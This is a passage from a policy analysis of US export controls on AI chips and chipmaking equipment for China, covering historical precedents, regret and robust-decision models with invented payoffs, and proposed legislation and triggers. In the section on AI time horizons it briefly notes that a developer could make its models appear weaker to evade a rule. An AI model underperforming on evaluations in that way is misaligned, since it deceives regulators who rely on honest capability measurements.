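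The reform kept the ban on sales to China. Hoffner thinks this made the reform politically possible, since lawmakers could help American companies sell elsewhere without appearing soft on China. China had developed its own rockets and satellites anyway.

### James Lewis on controls that backfired

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist, sees computers and satellites as part of a longer run of failures. In CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, he adds these examples:

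- Tighter controls on machine tools in the 1980s drove American toolmakers out of business.
- Restrictions on encryption software allowed foreign companies to overtake American ones, until the government lifted most of them in 1999.
- The United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, which then built its own and became a strong competitor.

He argues that American officials keep underestimating how well other countries can find substitutes, and he expects the chip controls to leave China with a stronger chip industry. He acknowledges that a few controls have worked, such as those on the know-how for military jet engines.

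Lewis makes a good case that controls can create competitors, but some of his examples show that the damage can be reversed. He says American software companies became dominant once they could export encryption freely. He does not estimate how much of each industry's decline the controls caused, which proved hard to determine for satellites.

Despite the failures he lists, Lewis recommends in *The End of Export Controls* that chipmaking technology still be withheld from China, though he would allow sales of the chips themselves. Similarly, a National Academies panel on computers in 1991 wanted controls on computers to expire automatically, after two years for the cheapest and ten for the most expensive, but wanted no expiry for controls on the machines that make computer parts. Factories use those machines for much longer than computers, and a country without them struggles to build its own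 industry.

### Comparison with AI chips

| Controlled product | How fast it changed | Substitutes | Who could loosen the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers under CoCom | Fast | Smuggled machines and inferior copies | CoCom's members, by unanimous decision |
| Fast computers in the 1990s | Very fast | Clusters of ordinary parts | The president |
| Satellites | Slowly | European and Chinese ones | Congress |
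| AI chips | Very fast | Huawei's chips, in limited numbers, and smuggled or rented ones | The president and BIS |
| EUV machines | Slowly | None, though DUV machines can do some of the same work | The Dutch government, under American pressure |

AI chips most resemble the fast computers of the 1990s. BIS again sets its limits by a performance rating, and Chinese companies again link many weaker chips to make up for the lack of strong ones. If workstation or gaming chips become as fast as today's restricted chips, BIS will have to raise its limits or require licences for ordinary products.

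The present rules are harder to get around, however, because they also restrict the parts. In 1999 anyone could buy the processors for a cluster, but advanced processors and HBM are now scarce in China. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* notes that the 2022 rules, unlike earlier ones, covered the whole supply chain.

No earlier control covered a product quite like an EUV machine. CoCom had 17 members and also needed some cooperation from neutral Sweden and Switzerland, and when one company refused a sale, another often made it. ASML has no competitor that could do so. European companies were selling ITAR-free satellites within about three years because they already had a satellite industry, but China has no EUV industry to build on. The EUV control is likely to last longer than limits on chips, but it depends heavily on one ally, the Netherlands, whose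 government is already objecting to further American demands.

China is also much better able to resist export controls than the Soviet Union was. Galeev and Sastry point out that China sells technology abroad, recruits experts from companies such as ASML and TSMC, and can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. American officials should not expect China to waste smuggled technology as often as Soviet ministries did.

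Three cases cannot show how often long-lasting controls fail. These are famous partly because exporters complained and auditors investigated, and controls that work, as Lewis thinks some did for jet engines, attract less attention. The earlier policies, unlike the AI controls, did not rest on a prediction that one technology would soon settle the balance of power, so they offer little evidence about what governments do when such a prediction is wrong.

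## Decision analysis when the timeline is unknown

The US government has to choose a chip policy without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. Decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers several rules for making such choices. Analysts can use them to identify which disagreements about AI's arrival date would change the choice of policy, though they still have to estimate the hardest inputs some other way, such as how much a chip ban would slow China in 2035.

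### Expected value and regret

An analyst lists the policies and the possible futures, then gives each policy a payoff in each future. With three futures, a policy's expected value is:

expected value = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃

Here p is the probability of a future and u is the policy's payoff in it. The rule is only as reliable as the probabilities, and people who expect different timelines will disagree about them.

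Regret is the gap between what a policy yields in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have yielded. If denying chips would have yielded 10 and selling them yielded 2, the regret of selling is 8. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes officials as trying to avoid both under-controlling and over-controlling, and regret measures both mistakes in the same units.

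An analyst using minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret across all possible futures is smallest. The method requires no probabilities, which makes it attractive when people can't agree on a date.

### An illustrative example

The payoffs below are invented. They measure how well the United States does, and higher numbers are better. Under full denial, the United States sells China neither advanced chips nor chipmaking machines. Under the middle policy, it sells older chips but not the newest chips or the machines. Under open sales, it sells both chips and machines.

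| Policy | AI before 2031 | AI in 2031–2040 | AI after 2040 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full denial | 10 | 5 | −4 | 6 |
| Middle policy | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Open sales | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Full denial does best if transformative AI comes early, because China is then short of every kind of chip. It does worst if transformative AI comes late, because the United States has given up sales and strained its alliances for many years for little benefit. The two stricter policies do equally well if it comes in the 2030s, when most chips sold today will be obsolete but the limits on chipmaking machines may still hold back Chinese factories.

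The best payoffs in the three futures are 10, 5 and 2. Full denial has no regret unless AI comes late, when its regret is 2 − (−4) = 6. The middle policy has regrets of 4, 0 and 1, and open sales has regrets of 10, 5 and 0. The middle policy is therefore the minimax regret choice, because its largest regret, 4, is the smallest of the three.

Maximizing expected value can lead to a different choice. Full denial scores 4 points more than the middle policy if AI comes early and 5 points fewer if it comes late, so it has the higher expected value only if early AI is more than 1.25 times as likely as late AI.

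Someone could therefore favour full denial without thinking that early AI is likely. A person who gives the three futures probabilities of 35%, 40% and 25% expects AI in the mid-2030s, but full denial still scores highest, by 4.5 to 4.35. With probabilities of 25%, 40% and 35%, the middle policy scores highest, by 3.85 to 3.1. Open sales scores highest only if the chance of a late arrival is above 83%.

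The result depends on how much the older chips help China. If the middle policy's early payoff is 3 instead of 6, its largest regret rises to 7 and full denial becomes the minimax-regret choice. The two policies tie at a payoff of 4.

That payoff depends on which chips the United States sells and how many. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* notes that the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth, so an older American chip can still be better than anything China makes. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) analyses H200 exports at several quantities.

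Beijing can also limit chip sales. If it let its companies buy only a fifth of the older chips on offer, the harm from selling them if AI comes early and the benefit if it comes late would both shrink to roughly a fifth. The break-even odds would stay at 1.25, but the choice between full denial and the middle policy would matter much less. This is close to what happened in 2026, when Beijing kept most of the H200s out.

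The table also cannot show the separate effect of the equipment controls. Before 2031, most of the middle policy's six-point advantage over open sales should come from withholding the newest chips, since new equipment takes about five years to affect AI models.

Minimax regret gives a future with a 1% chance as much influence as one with a 60% chance. Its recommendation can also change when someone adds an option that nobody should choose. Suppose Congress considers a still harsher policy with payoffs of 13, 4 and −8. The best early payoff is now 13, so the middle policy's largest regret rises to 7, while full denial's stays at 6. Full denial becomes the recommendation, even though the harsher policy's own largest regret is 10, the highest of the three. An official could exploit this by choosing which proposals to put on the list.

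### Which way recent AI forecasts erred

Since the break-even odds depend on probabilities, it helps to know whether forecasters have expected AI too early or too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
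| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

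Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders mostly overestimated it, and not by much. A reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would usually have been right. Events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, which many people considered extreme.

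AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to point the other way. By August it had settled five prominent predictions, and four were wrong because they expected too much too soon, such as Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so it is a poor guide to typical forecasters. Its results fit Todd's finding that the boldest people's forecasts were somewhat early.

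Todd's scores are a good reason to move some probability from the late future to the early one, but how much is less clear. The forecasts covered one 18-month period, so a single unexpected acceleration made many of them wrong at once. Todd partly blames his own errors on doubting that the faster trend of 2024 would continue. Forecasters who have learned from such errors may now be well calibrated, or they may overcorrect.

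Most of the forecasting errors concerned test scores and revenue, while the value of export controls depends on economic and military power. Forecasters who expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now were right, which fits the normal-technology view.

AI systems could eventually improve the forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how one event would change the chance of another, remain an open challenge for them. Export policy needs conditional forecasts, such as how many chips Huawei would make in 2032 if the United States stopped selling H200s.

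### Testing a policy across many futures

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision making for problems where probabilities are unreliable or disputed. Lempert, one of its main developers, uses "deep uncertainty" for cases where the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how likely different futures are or how actions lead to consequences. Decisions about chip controls involve both kinds of uncertainty.

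The usual approach is to predict the future and then choose the best policy for it. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, warns that relying on predictions in this way can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous in a fast-changing world. Robust decision making starts with a policy and looks for the conditions that would make it fail:

1. Analysts and officials agree on a proposed policy and on what would count as success.
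2. A computer model runs the policy through a very large number of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. The analysts search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure.
4. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions, often by planning to change course, and test it again.

People who disagree about which future is most likely can still use the results. They only have to agree that a policy fails under certain conditions, and can then argue about whether those conditions are plausible enough to worry about.

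The method has been used outside AI. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied it to choosing which mix of munitions the American military should plan for. That problem resembles chip policy in one way, because planners must commit money years before they know which war, if any, they will fight.

A study of chip controls would vary at least the date of transformative AI, the speed of takeoff, the time China needs to copy a model, Chinese chip output, and the number of American chips Beijing would accept. It might find that denying China all American chips fails only under a combination of these conditions. For example, a late date for transformative AI might not do much to weaken the case for denial if Beijing would have refused the chips anyway.

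The comparison would depend heavily on how success is defined. In the illustrative table, only the middle policy yields at least 1 point in every future. If the target is 5 points, full denial and the middle policy each succeed in two futures, so the middle policy no longer has an advantage.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, examine robust satisficing, the rule for choosing policies behind such studies. Roughly, it recommends the policy that does well enough across the widest range of futures. They compare several ways of making this rule precise, which is necessary because the result of simply counting futures depends on how they are divided. With a target of 2 points, open sales succeeds in one future of three and the other policies succeed in two. If an analyst divides "after 2040" into five decades, open sales succeeds in five futures of seven, although nothing about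 the world has changed. To avoid this, the analyst has to give each period a weight, which brings back some of the dispute over probabilities.

### Formal models of chip controls

No published study appears to have applied robust decision making or minimax regret to AI export controls while treating the date of transformative AI as unknown. Existing formal models are mostly about how China or private companies would respond.

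*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* uses Stackelberg games, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The United States moves first, using its strength in semiconductors to force difficult trade-offs on China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises another game model, by Yoon and colleagues. In that model, very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation, while very loose ones let the rival keep evading them. The best controls fall in between, with well-targeted enforcement and manageable compliance costs for companies.

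Park (2021), in *A Model of the Chip War*, is more pessimistic. In his model, restricting a choke point in a supply chain encourages less productive firms to enter the market, and the sanction helps foreign companies and harms domestic ones unless almost all firms cooperate. These effects are long-term, so they would matter most if AI came late, but the model doesn't include a date for AI's arrival.

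The closest thing to a stress test is Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). The institute, a Washington think tank, opposed sales of the B30A, a weaker version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip designed for China. It built nine scenarios for 2026 by varying the share of American chips that reach China and whether those chips would otherwise have gone to other customers. These are some of the results, with the delay each would cause by the simple delay formula if effective compute grows tenfold a year:

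| Scenario for 2026 | American advantage in new AI computing power | Implied Chinese delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ban with no smuggling | 31 times | 18 months |
| Ban, but smugglers obtain 4% of American chips | About 12 times | 13 months |
| B30A sales on conservative assumptions | About 4 times | 7 months |

In these scenarios, smuggling 4% of the chips reduces the United States' lead nearly as much as moving from a leaky ban to legal sales does. A decision table that assumes perfect enforcement would therefore overstate the value of full denial. In the most extreme scenario, where every American chip company makes large sales, China is slightly ahead.

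The scenarios cover a single year, so they measure regret only for the case in which AI arrives soon. They do not cover a case in which it arrives in 2042, after Chinese factories have had time to improve. The Institute for Progress does distinguish between the short term, when it considers chip bans most useful, and the long term, when it wants tighter limits on chipmaking machines.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

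Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser when the controls began, and Tal Feldman proposed a less mathematical test in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. Instead of assigning payoffs, Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions, each with two possible answers:

- **How far does AI progress?** It may reach superintelligence and improve itself, or remain "bounded and jagged", meaning very good at some tasks but poor at others, with progress eventually stalling for a time.
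- **How hard is it to catch up?** Rivals may copy breakthroughs quickly, or may need hardware, data and expertise that are hard to reproduce.
- **Is China racing?** Beijing may push for the most advanced models, or concentrate on using AI and copying American advances.

The answers combine into eight worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Implication for export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
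| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten them as far as enforcement allows |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | None stated; protect models, compute and talent |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Useful for buying time, unless China has its own good chips |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | None stated; use a brief lead to build defences |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Still valuable, but should not hinder sales to other countries |
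| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | None stated; bring partners into an American system |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Less useful, and possibly harmful in extreme cases |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | None stated; spread American systems widely |

Sullivan and Feldman discuss export controls only in the four worlds where China is racing. This gap is important because public evidence suggests Beijing mainly wants self-sufficiency and widespread use of AI. In World Two, protecting American compute might include denying chips to China, but they do not work this out.

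The case for controls does not have to depend on superintelligence. In World Five, where AI is bounded but catching up is hard, slowing China down can still help in a long contest over ordinary technology. World Three shows that superintelligence alone is not enough to justify chip controls.

None of the three questions is about when superintelligence arrives. Arrival in 2029 and arrival in 2045 could both count as World One, although the later date would mean 16 more years of costs and of Chinese progress in chipmaking. A framework meant for export controls would need a separate question about whether superintelligence arrives before China can supply its own chips.

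Policy can also change which world occurs. Simple decision tables omit this effect because they give each world the same probability under every policy. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that tighter controls may make catching up harder and that Beijing will decide whether to race based partly on how fast AI is progressing. If strict denial convinced Beijing that AI would be decisive, it could turn World Two into World One.

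They advise officials to choose a base case, the world that seems most likely, and test each policy against it. They then advise looking at the worlds where the United States has most to lose, even if these are less likely, and hedging against them. That means finding out which policies work in several worlds, which the government could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong. They do not name a base case or test the present controls this way. In the illustrative table, the middle policy is the natural hedge, but only as long as the older chips do not help China much.

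### What the government can undo

A government can announce a new chip policy in a day, but it cannot recall chips already in Chinese data centres. The Carnegie Endowment cites an estimate that, without restrictions, China would probably buy more than 2 million chips in a year. If those chips were H200s, they would give China more than twice the computing power of the chips Huawei is making in 2026.

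The advantage from those chips fades as they become obsolete, but some of the benefits last. Chinese companies could use the chips to train models, test new methods and win customers, then spend the revenue on more research. OpenAI used most of its computing power for research in 2024, so even chips that are never used to serve customers can have lasting effects.

Denial also has effects that are hard to undo. Lawfare cites Federal Reserve researchers who found that chip controls reduced American companies' market value by more than $150 billion and that Chinese firms turned to other suppliers. Share prices can recover, as Nvidia's has, but customers who have switched to Huawei are harder to win back.

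But part of that loss has already happened. If new sales cannot undo it, as Bresnick suggests, only further losses should count against keeping the controls, not those since 2022.

The earlier table treats each policy as permanent. The government could instead start with full denial and relax it once early AI looks unlikely. This might raise the late payoff from −4 to −1 and reduce the largest regret from 6 to 3. Or it could start with the middle policy and tighten it when AI looks near. That might raise the early payoff from 6 to 7, which also gives a largest regret of 3. With these invented numbers, both flexible policies have a smaller largest regret than any of the three fixed ones.

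Whether a flexible policy should start by denying chips or by selling them depends on how much warning the government gets. Signs that AI is near might appear only a year or two ahead, when many of the chips already sold would still be useful, which favours denying first. But the evidence that AI is far off may consist mainly of years passing without it, so a government that denies first could bear the downsides for most of a decade before it felt confident enough to relax. Selling in limited numbers, or letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad, reduces the harm from a late warning.

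Either policy works only if officials revise the controls as conditions change, which ICLE urges them to do. Review dates written into the rules could encourage such revisions.

### Speeding up development at home

The same test gives a clearer answer about a race policy at home. The table below, whose payoffs are again invented, compares a crash programme with steady investment. The crash programme buys as many chips as possible and tries to build AGI first, while steady investment goes into power stations, research, skilled people and security.

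| Policy at home | AI before 2031 | AI in 2031–2040 | AI after 2040 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 8 | −2 | −6 | 10 |
| Steady investment | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| No special effort | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The crash programme does badly if AI comes late, because its chips will be obsolete by then. Steady investment is the best choice under minimax regret. The crash programme has a higher expected value only if the chance of AI before 2031 is at least 64%, and that threshold rises if most of the remaining probability falls after 2040. Full denial of chips could have a higher expected value even if the chance of AI before 2031 is only 35%. On these numbers, the case for a crash programme depends much more on short timelines than the case for full denial does.

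Even if AI comes early, haste might cause a disaster. Suppose a crash programme adds a probability q of losing control of an AI system, with a payoff of −20. The programme's payoff if AI comes early is then 8 − 28q, which is better than steady investment only if q is below about 14%. If the payoff from losing control is −100 instead, q must be below about 4%. People who are confident that AI is near but disagree about its safety could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a crash programme.

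Several authors prefer policies useful on many timelines. Sullivan and Feldman expect most futures to require computing power, energy, basic research, talent and large-scale manufacturing capacity. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, wants resilience and risk management to be core parts of a competitive national strategy. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that AI's long-term abilities may be easier to predict than next year's developments, and recommends arrangements that let rivals verify one another's weapons.

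Steady investment may be too slow. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) warns that some steps that now seem unnecessary will look urgent in hindsight, and argues that leaders should be ready to adapt whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI. Some preparation is fairly cheap. A government can approve data center sites, build power lines and improve security at AI laboratories before deciding whether to fill the sites with chips. If advanced AI then turned out to be near, the government could expand computing capacity quickly, and if not, other industries could use the electricity.

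## Laws and rules that expire or adjust when forecasts change

A flexible chip policy beats a fixed one only if officials actually revise it. They may not get around to it, and a rule written for one forecast can stay in force long after the forecast has failed. Lawmakers have four main ways to prevent this:

- **Sunset clause:** The rule ends on a set date unless someone renews it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft law in which two sections on AI developers would end after three years.
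- **Scheduled review:** Officials have to re-examine the rule by a set date, but it continues if they change nothing.
- **Moving threshold:** A formula raises or lowers the limit as chips improve, so nobody has to write a new rule each time.
- **Trigger:** A measured event, such as Chinese memory production passing a certain level, changes the rule or forces officials to decide whether to change it.

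A sunset clause and a scheduled review differ most when nobody acts, because the sunset ends the controls and the review leaves them in place. Letting the controls lapse by accident is the worse mistake if transformative AI is near, but keeping them by accident is worse if it is far off. Choosing a sunset over a review therefore favours the longer forecast, even though both seem neutral.

### What the law already allows

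The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main legal basis for the chip controls, has no end date. The 1979 law before it had one, but when Congress let that law expire, as it did several times, presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers. A sunset clause could likewise fail to end the chip controls unless Congress also limited those powers.

The 2018 act calls for regular updates to the control lists but sets no timetable for chips. It also exempts most export rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first. BIS therefore often issues interim final rules, which can take effect before it has considered public comments and can be revised afterwards. The bureau has made large changes to the chip rules about once a year since 2022, although no law required it to.

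A political change can overturn an export rule before any scheduled review or expiry. BIS issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and the new administration abandoned it in May, before companies had to comply. A review after one year would have come eight months later. The president had changed in those four months, but forecasts of AI hardly had. The H20 chip also went from restricted to approved in about four months.

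A scandal can also make tighter controls more likely, even if it has no bearing on when transformative AI will arrive. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026) reports that lawmakers and advocates thought Congress was more likely to pass chip bills after allegations that Jensen Huang had been in a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent.

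A review date cannot stop a president from reversing a policy early. Reviews are more useful when the evidence has changed but no powerful person is pressing for a new policy.

### What Congress may fix in place

Three chip bills were close to becoming law in early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that a House committee had advanced versions of all three and that the Senate's defence bill would probably include them. According to Faisal, leaders of both chambers had agreed by December 4 to put them in the final defence bill. The final text was due within days and may differ from the earlier versions described here.

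| Bill | Main dates | What could loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Chip thresholds stay fixed until 24 months after a required strategy | A majority vote of officials from several agencies, after that period |
| Chip Security Act | Tracking of exported chips within one year, then yearly reviews from the second year to the fifth | A waiver if foreign chips are plentiful |
| MATCH Act | 150 days for allies to match American equipment controls | American permission to service restricted machines |

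The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists a fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which is not among the three in the defence package. Faisal reports, however, that the AI OVERWATCH Act now also addresses Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres.

The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would limit officials' discretion the most. The U.S. Senate version, introduced in April, would ban sales to China of data-centre chips with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more, which covers Blackwell chips but not the H200. It would also ban chips rated 4,800 or more if they first went on sale after January 1, 2026. An H100 rates about 15,800, and the average AI chip that Huawei makes this year is roughly twice as powerful as the limit for new American chips.

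A limit that low makes some sense if transformative AI arrives by 2031 and every chip matters. On a longer timeline, Huawei could offer Chinese companies better chips than any new data-centre chip American companies could sell them. Officials could not raise the limit quickly. If the Commerce Department submitted the required strategy in June 2027, they could not change the numbers until June 2029, and then only if they found no harm to national security. They could add chips to the licensing list at any time, so for those two years they could only tighten the controls.

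Faisal describes the ban on Blackwell-class chips as lasting at least 18 months, but it may not expire automatically. The House version of the bill, as introduced, lets officials change the thresholds for licensed chips starting 18 months after a required strategy. If the final bill works that way, the restrictions will stay in place unless officials change them.

The Senate version also temporarily bans licences for all the chips it covers, including the H200. The ban ends 14 days after Commerce submits its strategy for winning the AI race. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration can shorten or prolong the ban depending on whether it wants to sell chips. Because officials control when the ban ends, the provision does little to make policy follow the evidence.

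After that, Commerce would have to send each proposed licence to Congress for 30 days. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this with the process for arms sales since 1976. Congress could block a sale by joint resolution, but the president could veto the resolution, so this would rarely stop a sale the president wanted. Officials would also have to certify that a sale does not hurt America's lead over China in total computing power. This condition might matter more, because almost any sale would fail it if it is read literally.

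The Chip Security Act comes closer to an adaptive rule. The version proposed in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require Commerce to assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips are. Commerce could waive the tracking requirements if they unduly burdened American companies and conflicted with national security, and if its other powers could not deal with a large supply of foreign chips. It would have to give Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days before any waiver. The text does not specify how large the foreign supply must be.

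The act's dates are less suited to short timelines. If it becomes law this month, Commerce has until December 2028 to finish its first review and up to two more years to require better tracking. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, objects that some of the deadlines are longer than her AI timelines. The deadlines are maximums, as she notes, so Commerce could act sooner.

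### The newest American chip or the best Chinese chip

Fixed thresholds become outdated as chips improve, as the limits on fast computers did in the 1990s. Companies can also design chips to get around them. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025) quotes former officials who described the H20 chip as "designed specifically to work around export control thresholds". BIS limited processing power, and the H20 had little of it, but the chip outperformed the H100 at running trained models.

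The AI OVERWATCH Act would close that gap by also limiting memory speed, but it exempts chips that companies do not design or market for data centres. Chinese companies have ordered millions of Nvidia's workstation cards mainly to run AI models, so the exemption could create another gap.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defended H20 sales on the grounds that the chip was far behind America's best. A moving threshold could follow the same reasoning, for example by allowing any chip up to half as powerful as Nvidia's average chip that year. In July 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed instead setting the limit slightly above what China can make.

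| | Half of Nvidia's average | Just above China's best |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in 2026 | About 2 H100-equivalents | A little over 0.8, if Huawei's 910C is the benchmark |
| If American chips double in power | Doubles | Stays the same |
| If Chinese chips double in power | Stays the same | Doubles |
| Evidence needed | Published specifications | Estimates of Chinese production |

John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, set out a detailed version that August in a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP:

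1. Intelligence agencies assess each year which chips China can make on a commercial scale.
2. BIS sets limits slightly above those chips on processing power, performance density, connection speed and memory bandwidth.
3. The same limits apply to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies.
4. BIS also refuses sales that would raise China's total computing power above 10% of America's.

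A threshold based on Chinese chips depends much less on AI forecasts. It stays strict while China lacks good chips, whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2040. It loosens as China's chips improve, because withholding American chips then achieves less. A threshold based on American chips loosens whenever Nvidia's chips improve, even if Huawei's haven't. Nvidia's H200 would probably be too powerful to export to China under Moolenaar's plan, since it has about a third more processing power than Huawei's 910C.

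The plan is hard to carry out because outsiders struggle to count Chinese chips. Moolenaar relied on a Commerce Department projection that was about a quarter of Huawei's actual 2025 output. Because Huawei used so much TSMC silicon, the projection may have been right about what Chinese factories produced but a poor guide to China's total computing power, which the 10% cap depends on.

The cap could also defeat the plan's other purpose of keeping China dependent on American chips. By Segal's figures, China already had a fifth as much AI computing power as the United States in May 2025, twice the proposed maximum. If BIS counted all installed chips, it would have had to refuse every sale from the start.

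### Events that could serve as triggers

Published research and forecasts cover at least four developments that could prompt a change in the controls. The levels below are only illustrations.

| Development | Event | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM output | CXMT devotes 100,000 wafers a month to HBM | Consider looser chip controls |
| Chinese EUV machines | A Chinese factory uses them to make chips in volume | Consider looser equipment controls |
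| Lag of Chinese models | The average lag halves or doubles | Find the cause before changing anything |
| AI time horizons | AI usually completes tasks that take a skilled person a month | Consider tighter chip controls |

Wafer counts would not show how many memory stacks work, and they would leave out the slower memory in half of Huawei's chips this year. CXMT could also hide HBM production by reporting it as ordinary memory. Teardowns of new Huawei chips would be a useful check on which memory the chips contain, but would not show how many chips exist.

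A "working" EUV machine could mean one that produces light, prints a test chip or runs in a factory every day. ASML took more than a decade to go from early machines to commercial production. If American law loosened at the first working prototype, China would have a strong reason to announce one. A trigger based on chips that customers can buy would be harder to fake, but it might take effect too late if Huawei gets similar results by stacking chips.

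The lag between American and Chinese models is the most ambiguous of the four. It could shrink because Chinese chips have improved, which is a reason to loosen the controls, or because smuggling has grown, which is a reason to enforce them better. The measured lag can also be misleading, because Chinese companies can train models to do well on particular tests and companies in both countries can keep their best models private.

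An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Because this measures what AI can do, policymakers could use it to correct a mistaken timeline. But the tasks mostly involve software, and success at them may not translate into military or economic power. A developer could also tune its models for the tests, or make them look weaker to avoid a rule.

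The trigger would also have to come early, because chip controls take one to two years to affect training. If time horizons doubled every four months, models would go from doing a day's work to doing 64 days' work in two years. A government that waited for the longer tasks before acting would lose two years in which the controls could have been taking effect.

For these reasons, a trigger should probably force a decision by a set date rather than change the rule automatically. Congress could also require better data. Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed that the AI strategy compare Chinese and allied chip production and assess whether China would cut back its own chip programme if it could buy American chips. That assessment covers only fiscal 2026 and 2027. Moylan, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed a report on Chinese AI and its supply chains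 within 180 days, then yearly for three years. Neither proposal would provide the figures for the 2030s that a long-timeline policy needs.

### Waiting, lobbying and tired allies

A sunset clause could lead China to wait for the end date instead of making concessions. A Chinese chipmaker that expected to buy ASML's machines freely in 2031, for example, might postpone an expansion. But waiting would leave China short of chips it needs now, and a company that waits for ASML buys less from Chinese toolmakers, which would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. Beijing probably would not trust the date anyway, after so many American reversals. A trigger avoids the problem because it has no fixed date, but China could manipulate the number it depends on.

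A known end date also lets companies time their lobbying. They would only need to block a renewal, which is much easier than repealing a law. But Nvidia already lobbies without one, and Senator Jim Banks says it spent $5 million opposing an earlier chip bill. Congress could make renewal easier by guaranteeing a vote, or it could instead use a review that leaves the controls in place if lawmakers cannot agree.

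Frequent changes to export limits can deter investment, because chips take years to design and the US government can revise the limits overnight. Sudden restrictions on the H20 chip cost Nvidia billions of dollars. A published formula would give companies more warning, but it would also help them design chips that just comply. Reporting rules are much cheaper to adjust. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects the Chip Security Act's information requirements to cost less than $214 million a year for companies that don't need a licence.

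Allies have the best reason to dislike frequent revision. The Netherlands took 11 months to follow the American equipment controls of October 2022. If Washington revised its equipment list every year and allies needed that long to catch up, the lists would hardly ever match, and Chinese buyers could keep exploiting the differences. Yearly changes suit chip thresholds better, because American companies design most of the chips. Washington could revise the equipment controls every three or four years, on dates agreed with the Dutch and Japanese governments. That schedule would also fit the roughly five years that new equipment controls take to affect AI models.
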